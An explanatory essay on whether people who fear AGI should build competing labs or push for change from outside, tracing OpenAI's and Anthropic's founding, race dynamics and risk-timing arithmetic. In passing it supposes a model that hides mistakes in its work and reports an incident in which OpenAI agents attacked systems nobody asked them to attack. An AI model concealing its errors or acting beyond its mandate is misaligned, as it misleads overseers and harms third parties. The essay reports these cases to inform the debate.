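# Racing to AGI with a safety mission: whether critics of AI labs should build a competing lab or press for change from outside

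## What is the conflict, and how did AI labs come to be founded against each other?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several of the companies trying hardest to build it were founded by people who distrusted another company in the field. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they did not want Google to build AGI first, and in 2021 a group of senior staff who had left OpenAI started Anthropic. Both groups set out to build AGI even though they thought it might do enormous harm. People who share their fear still disagree about whether founding another lab was a sensible response, or whether critics do better to press for change from outside.

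### The terms, and one decision

Definitions of AGI differ between labs and sometimes within one. In April 2018 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, circulated a draft Charter that defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. In a court filing seven years later, OpenAI (2025) defined it only as AI that has "the ability to outperform humans". One could try to test the older definition occupation by occupation, but the newer one doesn't specify how many tasks AI must outperform humans at, or by what margin.

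A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Staying at the frontier depends largely on money and computing power, and the founders badly underestimated how much they would need. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger TheZvi's close reading of Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

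Inside such a lab, capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm. Much safety research concerns alignment, or getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. In practice the two kinds of research overlap, because a model that reliably does what its users ask is safer in many settings and is also a better product. Anthropic (2021) combined these aims when it announced its first big funding round, promising "more capable, general, and reliable" systems.

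A safety mission can conflict with staying at the frontier, as OpenAI's 2018 draft Charter shows. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they feared a late race to AGI with no time for adequate precautions. They also wrote that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", which meant keeping up in a race they hoped would not happen.

Suppose a lab finishes training a model in March. Its safety team has noticed that the model sometimes hides mistakes in its work, and asks for two more months to find out how often and why. A rival plans to launch a comparable model in April.

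If the lab waits, it loses some customers to the rival, along with money that would have paid for the computers to train its next model. Some researchers leave because they want to work on the best system, and officials who were asking the lab for advice start asking the rival. The public still gets a powerful model in April, possibly a less tested one, so the two-month delay may achieve little. If the lab releases in March, its users find the remaining faults, and the rival's managers, who face the same choice, have another reason to cut their own testing short. This pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because others might get ahead is called race dynamics, and it doesn't require anyone to be reckless or insincere.

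An ordinary company would have only the commercial argument for releasing in March. Staff at a lab with a safety mission can also argue for the early release on safety grounds, since falling behind would mean losing the influence that was supposed to make AGI safer. It is hard for outsiders, or the staff themselves, to tell when that argument is right and when it is just convenient.

In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 to try to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). The sequence shows one executive responding within weeks to both the pressure to slow down and the pressure to keep up with competitors, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic cut any test short.

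### OpenAI, 2015: "someone other than Google"

The best evidence of the founders' motives is a set of emails that became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines emails from the court record with others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Each side had an interest in which emails were released, and some passages are redacted. But the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, so the emails are better evidence of motive than the interviews the founders have given since.

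On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI under some kind of nonprofit. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

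Google was a particular concern because it had recently bought DeepMind, the AI lab led by Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and claimed that it had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Musk was describing a rival, and the emails contain no evidence for his claim. Two months later, in a draft answer for a newspaper, he expressed the same fear more politely, writing that the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

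*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the founding statement of 11 December 2015, which describes a nonprofit that has no need to earn a return and can put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. The statement does not present Google as a danger. Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning. The founders publicly presented OpenAI as a better kind of institution, but in private they also wanted to beat Google.

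The word "safely" has since been dropped from the statement. In Conn's copy, the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The version now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), reads "as possible" and doesn't note a change. The edit may be trivial, but it removed the only caution in the sentence.

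OpenAI was already competing with other AI labs on the day it was announced. That morning, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments because he thought the $100 million first planned would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit actually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

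OpenAI also had a critic within a month. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court record, wrote to Musk that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk, and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told his colleagues that the concern was valid if AI capability rose suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, and "possibly" into the medium term, because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The critic had identified a real problem, which Sutskever partly conceded in private while the founders kept praising openness in public.

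### Musk's break, 2017–2018

By July 2017 Sutskever had a list of what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building *safe* AGI. It had to have the best AI results every year, expand from 600 specialised processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 people to 200 by 2020, and secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Safety research is not on the list, perhaps because he took it for granted, but the list shows that nineteen months after the founding, the pressure was on results, hardware and hiring.

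All of this needed more money than donors seemed likely to give, so the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally" have initial control, though he expected a growing board to dilute it quickly. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him they had been careless about what such control would mean if the project succeeded. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, which they and Musk both feared Hassabis might create, and that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator instead. This was the same argument that had justified founding OpenAI against Google. Musk answered within ten minutes that he would stop funding the organisation until its leaders committed to staying.

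In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who by then worked for Musk at Tesla, argued that a lab that could not seriously compete but published its research openly might be "making things worse", since Google could copy each advance at once and run it at a scale OpenAI could not afford. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding it from Tesla's revenue. Musk passed this on to Sutskever and Brockman as "exactly right". Brockman had taken a different view the night before, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should grow, try to remain a nonprofit and keep the moral high ground.

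Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2024, responding to his lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that he had said he would build a competitor inside Tesla. The emails support part of this. In January he wrote that he could see only two paths, one of which was a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. In March Shivon Zilis, who worked with both sides, was helping to draft an announcement that presented Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab".

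Musk's reasons for leaving OpenAI, as recorded at the time, were that it was too weak to matter against Google and that he could not have control of it. His complaint that OpenAI had sold out came mostly later. In October 2022 he texted Altman that the company's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch", and by 2024 he was alleging that OpenAI had become beholden to Microsoft, its largest investor, as Fortune (2024) reported. He had raised a similar concern in 2016, when he objected strongly to a Microsoft contract that would have made OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. But he was not objecting to profit as such in 2017, when he bargained for majority ownership of a for-profit OpenAI. He went on to found his own AI company, xAI.

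### Anthropic, 2020–2021

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and worked on the language models that made its name, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When he left in December 2020, both sides were courteous. OpenAI (2020) announced that he and a few colleagues planned a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei had told his co-workers that they all shared the goal of safe AGI that benefits humanity. He, his sister Daniela and five others launched Anthropic about four weeks after leaving, according to the chronology in The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. In May 2021 they raised $124 million in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and said they would work on systems that people could steer and interpret, without criticising OpenAI or mentioning a race.

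Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*, quote a press report on the split between OpenAI and Anthropic's founders. Two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the year OpenAI added a profit-making arm.

Amodei later said he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in the sincerity of its leaders, not because of technical disagreement. By his account, as summarised by The Decoder, they kept the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases to themselves. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was little point in arguing with people whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that instead "you go off and do your thing, they go off and do their thing". He also hoped that Anthropic's existence would cause other organisations to become "more like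 us", according to a TIME interview cited in Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026).

The statements of 2020 may well conceal a quarrel, since people who leave an employer have good reasons to be polite, and the anonymous sources on the Microsoft deal suggest that there was one. But the later account also serves Amodei's interests, because he now competes with OpenAI and the claim that its leaders cannot be trusted helps him sell his product. The launch announcement does not mention the hope of changing other labs by example. The forecast of less product development looks wrong, since Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026.

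By June 2024, the pattern was familiar enough for the columnist Matt Levine to joke about it. In a line reposted by Willison (2024), he observed that OpenAI, founded to build AGI safely and away from commercial pressure, periodically produces a new firm founded to build AGI safely and away from the commercial pressure at OpenAI. Sutskever had just announced one such firm, Safe Superintelligence.

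### Three questions in one email

In a May 2015 message, Altman went in a few lines from thinking that nobody can stop AI to a plan for building it first. People arguing about the labs often make the same jump, skipping three questions that a person can answer separately.

Whether anyone should build AGI fast depends on what an early arrival would bring and on how much of the safety work needs time. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally. His father died in 2006 of an illness that was about 50% fatal, and within four years a breakthrough had made it 95% curable. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he says it makes him angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. A year later, while still running a frontier lab, he was publicly asking the whole industry to slow down.

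Whether a cautious person or lab should take part depends on what would happen if they didn't. Even if AGI is inevitable, one more competitor could make it arrive sooner or in worse conditions, so "It's going to happen anyway" does not settle the matter. Karpathy had roughly this worry about a weak and open OpenAI. People with the same fear also make different choices. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes a week in September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was quitting because he feared that his employer and its rivals were building something that could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at the same company, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but he did not announce a resignation.

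A critic can warn of a risk without proposing an alternative. The anonymous correspondent of January 2016 proposed none, but whether open publication raises the risk does not depend on what the person pointing it out has built. If a critic demands that a lab stop, though, the lab can fairly ask what its rivals would do next, and a critic who wants to be useful needs some answer. That answer could just as easily be a law or an inspection regime as a new company.

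Labs and their defenders tend to reply that such critics should build AGI better themselves. Musk and Amodei both did more or less that. The reply is a good one if a safer lab can reach the frontier without adopting the habits it was founded to correct and without making other labs speed up.

Many critics say they can change this from outside. Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety and does not run a lab, described the companies' leaders in September 2026 as well-meaning people trapped in a race to the bottom, and urged them to make their voluntary commitments legally binding. This would work only if someone with power over the labs agreed. The same weekend, President Trump defended his administration's light regulation of AI and said that those raising the alarm were talking about "things that won't happen".

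## Why do people who fear AGI build it?

Most people who fear AGI and build it anyway give some version of this reason: they expect somebody to build it, and they would rather it were somebody careful. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic calls this a calculated bet. OpenAI's leaders made a similar bet in their 2018 draft Charter.

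Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since decided to drop out. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely, though "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did support slowing down, and in the same essay he delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, WPXI reported. Hours later Altman and Brockman, who also meant to keep building AI, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

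### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case for taking part looks like this:

1. Somebody will probably build AGI, whoever abstains.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take, and the difference changes the risk.
3. A careful lab at the frontier can do safety research, set norms and influence law in ways that outsiders cannot.
4. These gains outweigh the harm done by adding a competitor.

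The conclusion is that a careful person who enters the race makes the world safer. Amodei argues that Anthropic, by operating carefully, could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been if the company didn't exist. That seems the right test, but it's demanding. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and a lab with excellent safety practices still fails if its arrival makes other labs sufficiently more dangerous.

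### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI from the existing labs would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe and AGI from a careful entrant would carry 15%. Suppose that only the first AGI matters, and that the entrant has a one-in-three chance of building it. If the entrant stays out, the risk is 30%. If it enters, the risk is a third of 15% plus two-thirds of 30%, which is 25%.

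That assumes the rivals carry on as before. If they respond to the new competitor by testing less, and their risk rises by *d* percentage points, the total risk with the new lab becomes 25 + (2/3)*d* percent. This is below the 30% risk without the new lab only if *d* is less than 7.5. So a founder who halves the risk inside her own lab loses the whole benefit if her rivals' risk rises from 30% to 37.5%.

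Now suppose that without the entrant there was a 20% chance that everyone would have stopped before building AGI. Staying out then carries a risk of only 24%, which is 80% of 30%. If entry removes the chance of a stop, it carries a risk of at least 25%, so it is worse even if it has no effect on the rivals. Without such an effect, though, entry is worse only if it removes nearly all of that chance, leaving less than 4%. If entry also raised the rivals' risk by three points, staying out would be better unless at least an 11% chance of a stop remained.

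Influence on the rivals can also work in the entrant's favour. Say its research and example reduce their risk by three points, to 27%. The total risk with entry is then 23%, lower than the 24% without it, even though nobody will stop. This is why defenders talk more about changing other labs than about the quality of their own product.

Assuming that only the first AGI matters strongly favours the entrant. If both the entrant and the rivals build AGI, and each system carries an independent risk regardless of when it arrives, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 40.5%, against 30% without the entrant. Defenders reply that whoever builds AGI first will influence what people use it for and which rules later developers face. Amodei also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is wrong, being first is worth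 much less than the example suggests.

### Would someone build it anyway?

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) argues that powerful AI is inevitable. Amodei writes that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation. If one company does not build it, he argues, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads this as a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless.

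Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He now thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment.

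He could fairly say that new evidence changed his mind about the value of going slower. The January essay also allowed for a "slight moderation" of pace, if the democracies first denied autocracies the chips they need. But in January he objected that substantial slowing was impossible, and if he asked governments for a slower pace in September, he must now think it at least possible. His change of view suggests that people in his position should be less confident when they say what the industry cannot do, though it doesn't show that a slowdown will happen.

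Critics also say that the belief that AGI is inevitable helps bring it about. A researcher who joins a lab because they think AGI is coming anyway brings it a little closer, as does an investor who funds the lab for the same reason, and each can cite the other as evidence that it is coming. Amodei himself uses this argument in the opening of the January essay against people who think doom is inevitable, calling their belief false and "self-fulfilling". But in the same opening he describes humanity's passage through powerful AI as inevitable.

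The argument also depends on whether others would build AGI "nearly as fast". Researchers elsewhere had been considering similar methods before OpenAI released o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, but critics argue that other labs spent heavily on these methods only after OpenAI showed that they worked. If the same few teams keep making the discoveries that everyone else copies, their abstaining could delay AGI by years. Some critics guess that AGI would come five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. A delay that long would be well worth having even if somebody else eventually built AGI.

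Defenders answer that a founder decides for only one lab. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, both OpenAI and Google were already in the race, and neither would have stopped because seven people took other jobs. I think this answer is right as far as it goes. The claim that AGI will be built anyway is strong if only one lab stays out, but much weaker if all the leading labs do. A founder who relies on the claim to start a lab also adds another company that would have to agree to stop.

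The race also involves governments, and Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would remain even if every American lab agreed to stop. The philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author challenge the assumption behind this fear, that racing is at least in the racer's own interest. Focusing on powerful nations, they argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, partly by making nuclear conflict more likely and partly by leaving safety researchers too little chance to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, so the prize may be smaller than racers think. Finally, they argue that states have alternatives, mainly international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, that would deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

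If Dung and his co-author are right, the race is based on a mistake, and people can sometimes talk each other out of mistakes. A defender of taking part can accept this and still say that governments act on what they believe is in their interest. Cooperation also needs a way to check that the other side is keeping its word, and in January Amodei saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt. By September he had made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan, "to the extent this is possible". Defenders and opponents of taking part now disagree mainly about how likely such an agreement is and whether companies should keep building in the meantime.

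Calling a pause infeasible is also different from calling it undesirable. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. No authoritarian state would get ahead under such a pause, so his only remaining reasons to oppose it would be the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe. If those are enough for him to reject even a universal pause, then he is building AI partly because he wants it built, and the argument from inevitability explains less of his decision than it appears to.

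### Who decides that the careful lab is careful?

Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from AGI depends on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he objects to treating that chance as fixed. TheZvi agrees that developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable systems, and he considers even the standard that Anthropic wants others to match woefully inadequate.

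This disagreement changes the calculation. If the careful entrant's AGI carries a 25% risk rather than 15%, entry helps only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than 2.5 percentage points, instead of 7.5. If alignment is so hard that every developer faces nearly the same odds, almost any increase in competition would make entry do more harm than good.

Founders are also poor judges of how careful they are. The founders of OpenAI and of Anthropic each trusted themselves more than the lab they set out to rival, and both groups may have been right. But founders who were no more careful than the incumbents would probably trust themselves just as much, so that trust is weak evidence that they are more careful.

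Outside opinion offers a little evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to capture regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. That is a reporter's assessment of character, and a sincere person can still build a dangerous system. Amodei says that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic. If so, the two companies differ in degree, but the claim that Anthropic's incidents were less severe comes from Anthropic itself.

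The defenders' best answer is that nobody should have to rely on a founder's word. Amodei has written that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and Anthropic has begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company. TheZvi welcomes this but reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

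Evaluators can report what they find, but the company still decides whether to go on. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the November delay, points out that Anthropic alone judges when its safety work is good enough to resume. The promise to stop altogether has the same weakness. TheZvi found no explanation of why Amodei would discover that safe AI was impossible, if it was, or why he would then act on that discovery. It would help if the company specified a result that would lead it to stop and named someone outside the company who could say whether that result had occurred.

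### What does a place at the frontier buy?

According to Anthropic, commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The research argument is easier to defend. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Trying to solve alignment with them felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

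Safety researchers who need to study frontier models don't necessarily have to work for a company that builds them. A lab could give access to outsiders, who own no shares in it and have less reason to want the next training run. During a long pause, many other groups would also catch up with today's frontier and could study it themselves. Defenders of the labs reply that people inside them have the most experience with the newest systems and see them months before anyone else. They add that safety methods can fail as models improve, so somebody needs to test those methods on the newest models.

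Critics view that last point more pessimistically, because a method that needs checking on every new model offers no assurance about the model after next, when a failure might be too serious to learn from. A lab working at the frontier can test whether an existing method still works. It's harder to work out whether any method will keep working, and it's less obvious that a person needs the newest model to think about that problem.

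To change norms, Amodei relies on what he calls a race to the top, the hope that one lab's good safety practice will push rivals to match it. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible and specific, though the only evidence he offers for it is his own experience. TheZvi likes it too, but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practice even if it wasn't why they joined.

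Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. If a lab can influence others from second place, it has less excuse for trying to be first.

A careful lab can also unintentionally encourage others to build AI. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, grants that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried about alignment. But he calls the company one of the worst offenders, because if even the worried people are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". In a debate with Shapira, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem. But he wanted it to change its approach to government and tell officials that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

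A defender can answer Shapira that Google and OpenAI never needed Anthropic's permission. That is true, but Anthropic's example may still influence a young researcher deciding where to work or an official deciding how alarmed to be. Miles's suggestion would reduce some of this harm, because a company that openly says it would prefer everyone to stop does less to legitimize the others. Amodei's word "undesirable" has the opposite effect.

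Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence on legislation is discouraging. In January, about five years after the company was founded, he wrote that it had pushed very hard for chip export controls and judicious regulation, and that American policymakers had largely rejected both. He blamed the trillions of dollars a year that people expect to make from AI, and those expectations depend partly on the success of companies like his. Defenders can say that outsiders with the same proposals might have done even worse, and that he took some encouragement from the first few safety laws to pass. Still, anyone who founds a lab to influence legislation can expect a long wait, during which the lab goes on competing.

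### Two companies are harder to stop than one

Amodei concedes that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to WPXI, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of this speedup to help from AI. The estimate covers Anthropic's own pace, not how much its rivals speed up in response.

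A new lab makes the race harder to end, even if it doesn't cause other labs to speed up. It adds another company that has to agree to stop, or that a government has to restrain, and it brings investors, employees and customers who would lose something if it stopped. The race might end in two steps, with one lab dropping out this year and another in three years, so a founder's decision to stay out could help end the race even if it wouldn't do so alone. She overlooks this if she treats her decision as the last one anybody will make. Researchers make the same mistake when they stay in a job they think is harmful because the lab would replace them.

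Defenders of building a competing lab reply that the size of labs matters as well as their number. If one lab disappears, its staff, customers and money may go to the others, and a government could find one very large firm harder to restrain than several medium-sized ones. A hundred companies with one employee each are easier to shut down than one company with a hundred employees. A lab that asks for binding rules might also make agreement easier, because legislators can no longer assume that the whole industry opposes them.

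Both sides have a point, but they are partly discussing different situations. A company's size matters a great deal if a government wants to impose a limit. If the labs have to agree among themselves, each additional lab is another chance for the agreement to fail. The case for starting a lab therefore looks better to someone who expects governments to act, provided the new lab would support rules that bind it. Researchers use formal models of races to study how the number of competitors affects how careful they are, but these models can't predict how a particular company's investors will behave when a government asks it to stop.

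### "Someone else would do it worse"

Some people think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, and they would object to building AGI even if entry clearly reduced the total risk. In the illustration, entry lowers the risk from 30% to 25%, but five points of that 25% come from the AGI of an entrant that previously imposed no risk on anyone. These critics would say that the founder now imposes this risk herself and offers her rivals' conduct as an excuse.

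These critics compare building AGI to taking part in a murder. If several people are planning to kill Bob, it would be wrong for a bystander to join in, even with a method slightly less likely to kill him. Most of us would accept that without first asking for probability estimates.

Defenders object to the comparison because Bob would live if nobody attacked him, whereas they believe humanity is in danger whatever the entrant does. They prefer to compare the founder to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The surgeon may be right to operate even if the operation kills the patient. But a surgeon normally has the patient's consent, and no lab has obtained anything like it from the people it puts at risk. The surgeon comparison also assumes that the patient is already dying, so it depends on the disputed claim of inevitability.

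Critics argue that a firm rule against racing towards a possible extinction would lead to better results than case-by-case judgement, because people are bad at calculating the effects of their actions when the stakes are enormous and their own ambitions are involved. The rule would have to apply to every lab, including the most careful one. Defenders answer that rules against killing succeed because nearly everyone follows them. A lab that follows a rule the others ignore may give up its influence and protect nobody, as might a country that alone gave up its nuclear weapons.

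How much one lab would achieve by refusing to build AGI is partly a factual question. Defenders expect the other labs to carry on. Critics think a company that closed a business worth billions because it feared killing everyone would frighten the public and many of its rivals' employees. No frontier lab has done this, so neither side can cite a precedent. The critics are probably right that the closure would be enormous news, but the coverage could easily fade after a few weeks without any change in the law.

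Amodei's promise to stop doesn't fit well with the argument that "someone else would do it worse" if that argument rests on comparing risks alone. Suppose safe AGI turned out to be impossible, and the careful lab's version carried a 90% risk against its rivals' 95%. A founder who compared only those two numbers would keep building, but Amodei says Anthropic would stop. He therefore seems to accept that there is some level of risk a company may not impose on the world, even when its rivals would impose a higher one, and his moral critics would ask him what that level is.

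## Should those who want AGI soon help make it safe, and can speed itself be safer?

Many people worry more about having to wait for AGI than about AGI itself. They expect it to cure diseases and make the world much richer, so they count every year without it as a loss. Safety researchers can point out to them that a catastrophe would destroy these benefits or delay them for a long time, which gives anyone who wants AGI soon a strong reason to want it to be safe.

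### What the appeal proves

Suppose Maria thinks AGI has an 80% chance of going well, and a benefit is worth 3% less to her for each year it is delayed. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 81% is worth as much to her as getting AGI five months sooner. If a safety project would add that one percentage point but delay AGI by two months, she should support it.

Accidents that kill nobody can also delay AI development. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People who wanted OpenAI's next model soon therefore had a reason to wish the company had contained its agents better.

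But Maria can want safety research done without having much reason to do it herself. She benefits from a safer AGI whoever does the work, and her own contribution would probably change the odds by far less than a percentage point. If she cares only about her own future, she might sensibly leave the work to others, though even a tiny improvement could justify a career if she also cares about the billions of other people who would benefit. Her self-interest is a better reason to support rules that make every developer spend more on safety than to do the research herself, since a rule could change the odds more than her own work would.

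The appeal also gives her no reason to speed up capabilities research, because it depends on her accepting that some safety is worth some delay. She doesn't have to join a lab either. She could do safety research at a university or fund it at an independent evaluator, unless the project needs a lab's newest models.

Safety research can also lead a reckless developer to launch AGI. Suppose a company will launch at any risk below 10% and currently faces a risk of 15%. If a new technique lowers the risk to 9%, the company will launch when it would otherwise have waited. Binder (2021) gives a similar warning in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He argues that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. That is a reason to combine safety research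 with limits on what developers may launch.

### What a year of delay has to buy

Maria can also use her numbers to decide whether to accept a year's delay. If a good outcome today is worth V to her and a catastrophe is worth zero, launching now, with an 80% chance of survival, is worth 0.80V. A good outcome a year later is worth only 0.97V, so waiting is worth 0.97V times the new chance of survival. She should therefore wait if the delay raises that chance above 0.80/0.97, or about 82.5%, which is an increase of about 2.5 percentage points.

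Those 2.5 points are an eighth of the original 20% risk. If AGI already had a 95% chance of going well, a year's delay for safety work would have to raise that to about 98% to be worthwhile, removing more than half of the remaining risk. Above 97%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AGI perfectly safe. At 50%, a gain of about 1.5 points would be enough. Two people can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about a delay because one thinks AGI is much more dangerous.

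The 3% discount is a crude stand-in for what people lose by waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measures that loss directly in deaths and years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and assumes that AGI could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Remaining life expectancy would then rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. A 3% chance of living 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years, so launching AGI would increase the average remaining lifespan even if it had nearly a 97% chance of killing everyone.

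The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it can't settle whether to wait a year. Bostrom's assumptions about death rates do allow a comparison. At 80% survival, a year's delay would need to buy the following:

| What the calculation counts | Rise in survival needed |
|---|---|
| A 3% discount on AGI's benefits only | 2.5 points |
| Deaths during the wait, and the year of ordinary life, with no discount | 2.0 points |
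| Deaths, the year of ordinary life and a 3% discount | 1.4 points |
| The same, if life after AGI is twice as good | 2.9 points |

Adding a discount lowers the requirement from 2.0 points to 1.4 because it makes the distant centuries of a 1,400-year life nearly worthless today. The whole of that life is then worth only about 33 present years, so an ordinary year lived while waiting becomes a noticeable part of what Maria has to lose.

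To find the best date, Bostrom lets safety work remove a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the yearly rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after AGI. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With a 20% initial risk, this is the case when safety work removes only 5% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting then reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. The best wait is about three years if the work removes 20% a year, but only a little over one year if it removes 90%, because most of the risk is gone sooner.

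All this counts only people alive today, as Bostrom says openly. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would think a year's delay matters very little compared with the future that a catastrophe could destroy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent under "present circumstances". In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would use the calculation as a vague argument for acceleration, although it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that one can study a single part of ethics without endorsing it as the whole. Bostrom doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy, but Haggstrom's reaction suggests that the critic had reason to worry about how people would read them.

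### Growth, longer lives and the missing number

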